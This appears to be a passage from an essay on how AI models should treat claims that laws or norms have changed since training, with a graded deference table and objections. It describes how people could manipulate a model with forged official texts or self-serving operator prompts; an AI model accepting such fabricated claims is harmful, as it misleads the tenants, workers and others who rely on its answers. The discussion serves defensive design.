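A model should be more suspicious when a claim would unlock something it would otherwise refuse. How sure it needs to be also depends on the harm from each mistake. If F is the harm from accepting a false claim and S the harm from rejecting a true one, accepting the claim does less expected harm than rejecting it when the probability that it's true exceeds F/(F + S). Being 89% sure is enough if the two harms are equal, because the threshold is then 50%. But it is far too low if accepting a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, which raises the threshold to 99%.

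Claims that something is now forbidden usually need less support than claims that it is now allowed, because wrongly accepting one often leads only to unnecessary caution. But it can also do serious harm, for example if a tenant gives up their home after wrongly hearing that a right to object has been abolished.

### A graded rule of deference

A model defers to a source when it acts on that source's statement of a norm instead of the model's own. A sensible rule would have the model defer more to sources that are harder to fake and that have the authority to make or report the change.

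| Source of the report | Act on it | Check it | Warn the user | Refer to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text that the model retrieves itself | If it covers the user's place and the date of the events | For later changes | If its scope is disputed | If official texts conflict, or the issuer may have lacked the power to make the change |
| Authorised operator, such as the business running the service | For routine tasks | If the operator gains from the change at somebody else's expense | If the answer depends only on the operator's word | If the change would remove a safeguard |
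| Unsupported claim | If the action is safe under both the old rule and the new one | Whenever the model can search | If it cannot search | If a mistake would be serious or hard to undo |
| The model's own forecast | Not where an official body decides the norm | If a change is likely | If the user is planning ahead | If a lasting decision depends on it |

A model should defer most to official text, but only if it comes from a trustworthy source. A ruling that a user pastes into the conversation is only a claim, because anyone can write a convincing judgment, though its case name and date make it easier to check. The restriction that Bradley and Grove place on lower courts is also useful here, since a dissenting opinion is official but doesn't change the law.

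The model should search for statutes as well as judgments, since legal databases can take years to mark a decision as overridden by Congress. Even a low rate of false reports can matter when changes are rare. If a database reported 90% of real overrulings and wrongly reported an overruling for one in 10,000 unchanged precedents, a report about a precedent with a 0.03% prior probability of having been overruled would still be false about a quarter of the time. It would usually be worth opening the ruling itself.

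An operator often knows its field better than the model does. But suppose a property company tells its model that the notice landlords must give tenants has dropped from four weeks to two. The company benefits if the model accepts this. The model should look up the notice period before telling a tenant to leave. If it has no search tool, it should say that the figure comes from the company and suggest where to confirm it. An operator's report should have no effect on the developer's hard rules.

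When a user claims without support that a rule has changed, the safest response is often to recommend an action that works under either version. If a German tenant mentions the 2025 change that allows objections by email, a model with older training data could advise sending an email and also posting a signed letter before the deadline. The letter costs little, and the tenant could lose their home if the objection is in the wrong form. If no action works under both versions, the model can give both answers and say which one depends on the claim.

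Fable 5 should answer the law student's question this way. It could explain that *Humphrey's Executor* protected the commissioner as of January 2026, that the Supreme Court was then reconsidering it, and that the student should check for a ruling before relying on the answer. It could say this even if the student never claimed the law had changed, because its own forecast is reason enough to warn. To do so reliably, it needs today's date, which the surrounding software can supply.

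A model should give forecasts more weight where no official body decides the norm. If recent text suggests that employers increasingly accept remote work, a model can reasonably stop advising people to apologise for asking about it. A wrong guess about manners is usually easy to correct in the next message.

### The objection from manipulation

Critics of any rule like this can point out that it lets dishonest people change a model's behaviour without access to its weights. They only have to make a false statement look official, for instance by putting it on an imitation of a court's website. The worry is realistic, since Dahl and colleagues found that models often accepted invented overrulings.

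A model that never accepted reports of change would also be open to exploitation, because it would always favour whoever benefited from the law at its training cutoff. If a worker had cited the Ledbetter Act to a model trained before it passed, the model would not have accepted that the law had changed, and her employer would have benefited.

The graded rule reduces the danger by making the most harmful changes depend on the sources that are hardest to fake. Some danger remains, because someone who controls the legal database, or the system prompt of a large business, could mislead a model in every conversation at once. Developers could limit the damage by having the model compare two separately maintained official sources before high-stakes actions, and by recording which source each answer relied on. This would make the service slower and more expensive, so it is probably worth doing only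 where F is much larger than S.

### The objection from wasted forecasts

The opposite objection is that the rule makes a model ignore what it has good reason to expect. Both lower courts predicted correctly, the appeals court about *Wilko* and the district court about the flag salute. Children who refused to salute were better off with a judge who predicted the change than with one who waited for it. If models become better than lawyers at predicting courts, it seems perverse to tell them to apply a precedent that will probably be overruled within months.

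A forecast that the law will change keeps most of its value if the model reports it separately from the current law. A company about to sign a ten-year contract needs to know both what the law is and that it may soon change. It can then delay signing, add a clause or accept the risk. If the model advised the company as though the change had already happened, the company could lose in a lower court that still had to follow the old precedent, and an appeal could take years.

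Forecasts may also become self-fulfilling if many people act on them. If millions of users stopped relying on a precedent because their models predicted it would be overturned, the Supreme Court would have one less reason to keep it. A forecasting error could then change the law, although nobody has tested how large this effect would be.

The objection is strongest when the old norm causes serious harm that waiting would make permanent, as it could for a child expelled from school for refusing to salute the flag. A model still shouldn't tell the family that the law has changed. It can tell them that the precedent is weak, help them find a lawyer and draft the argument for overruling it, which leaves the decision to a judge.
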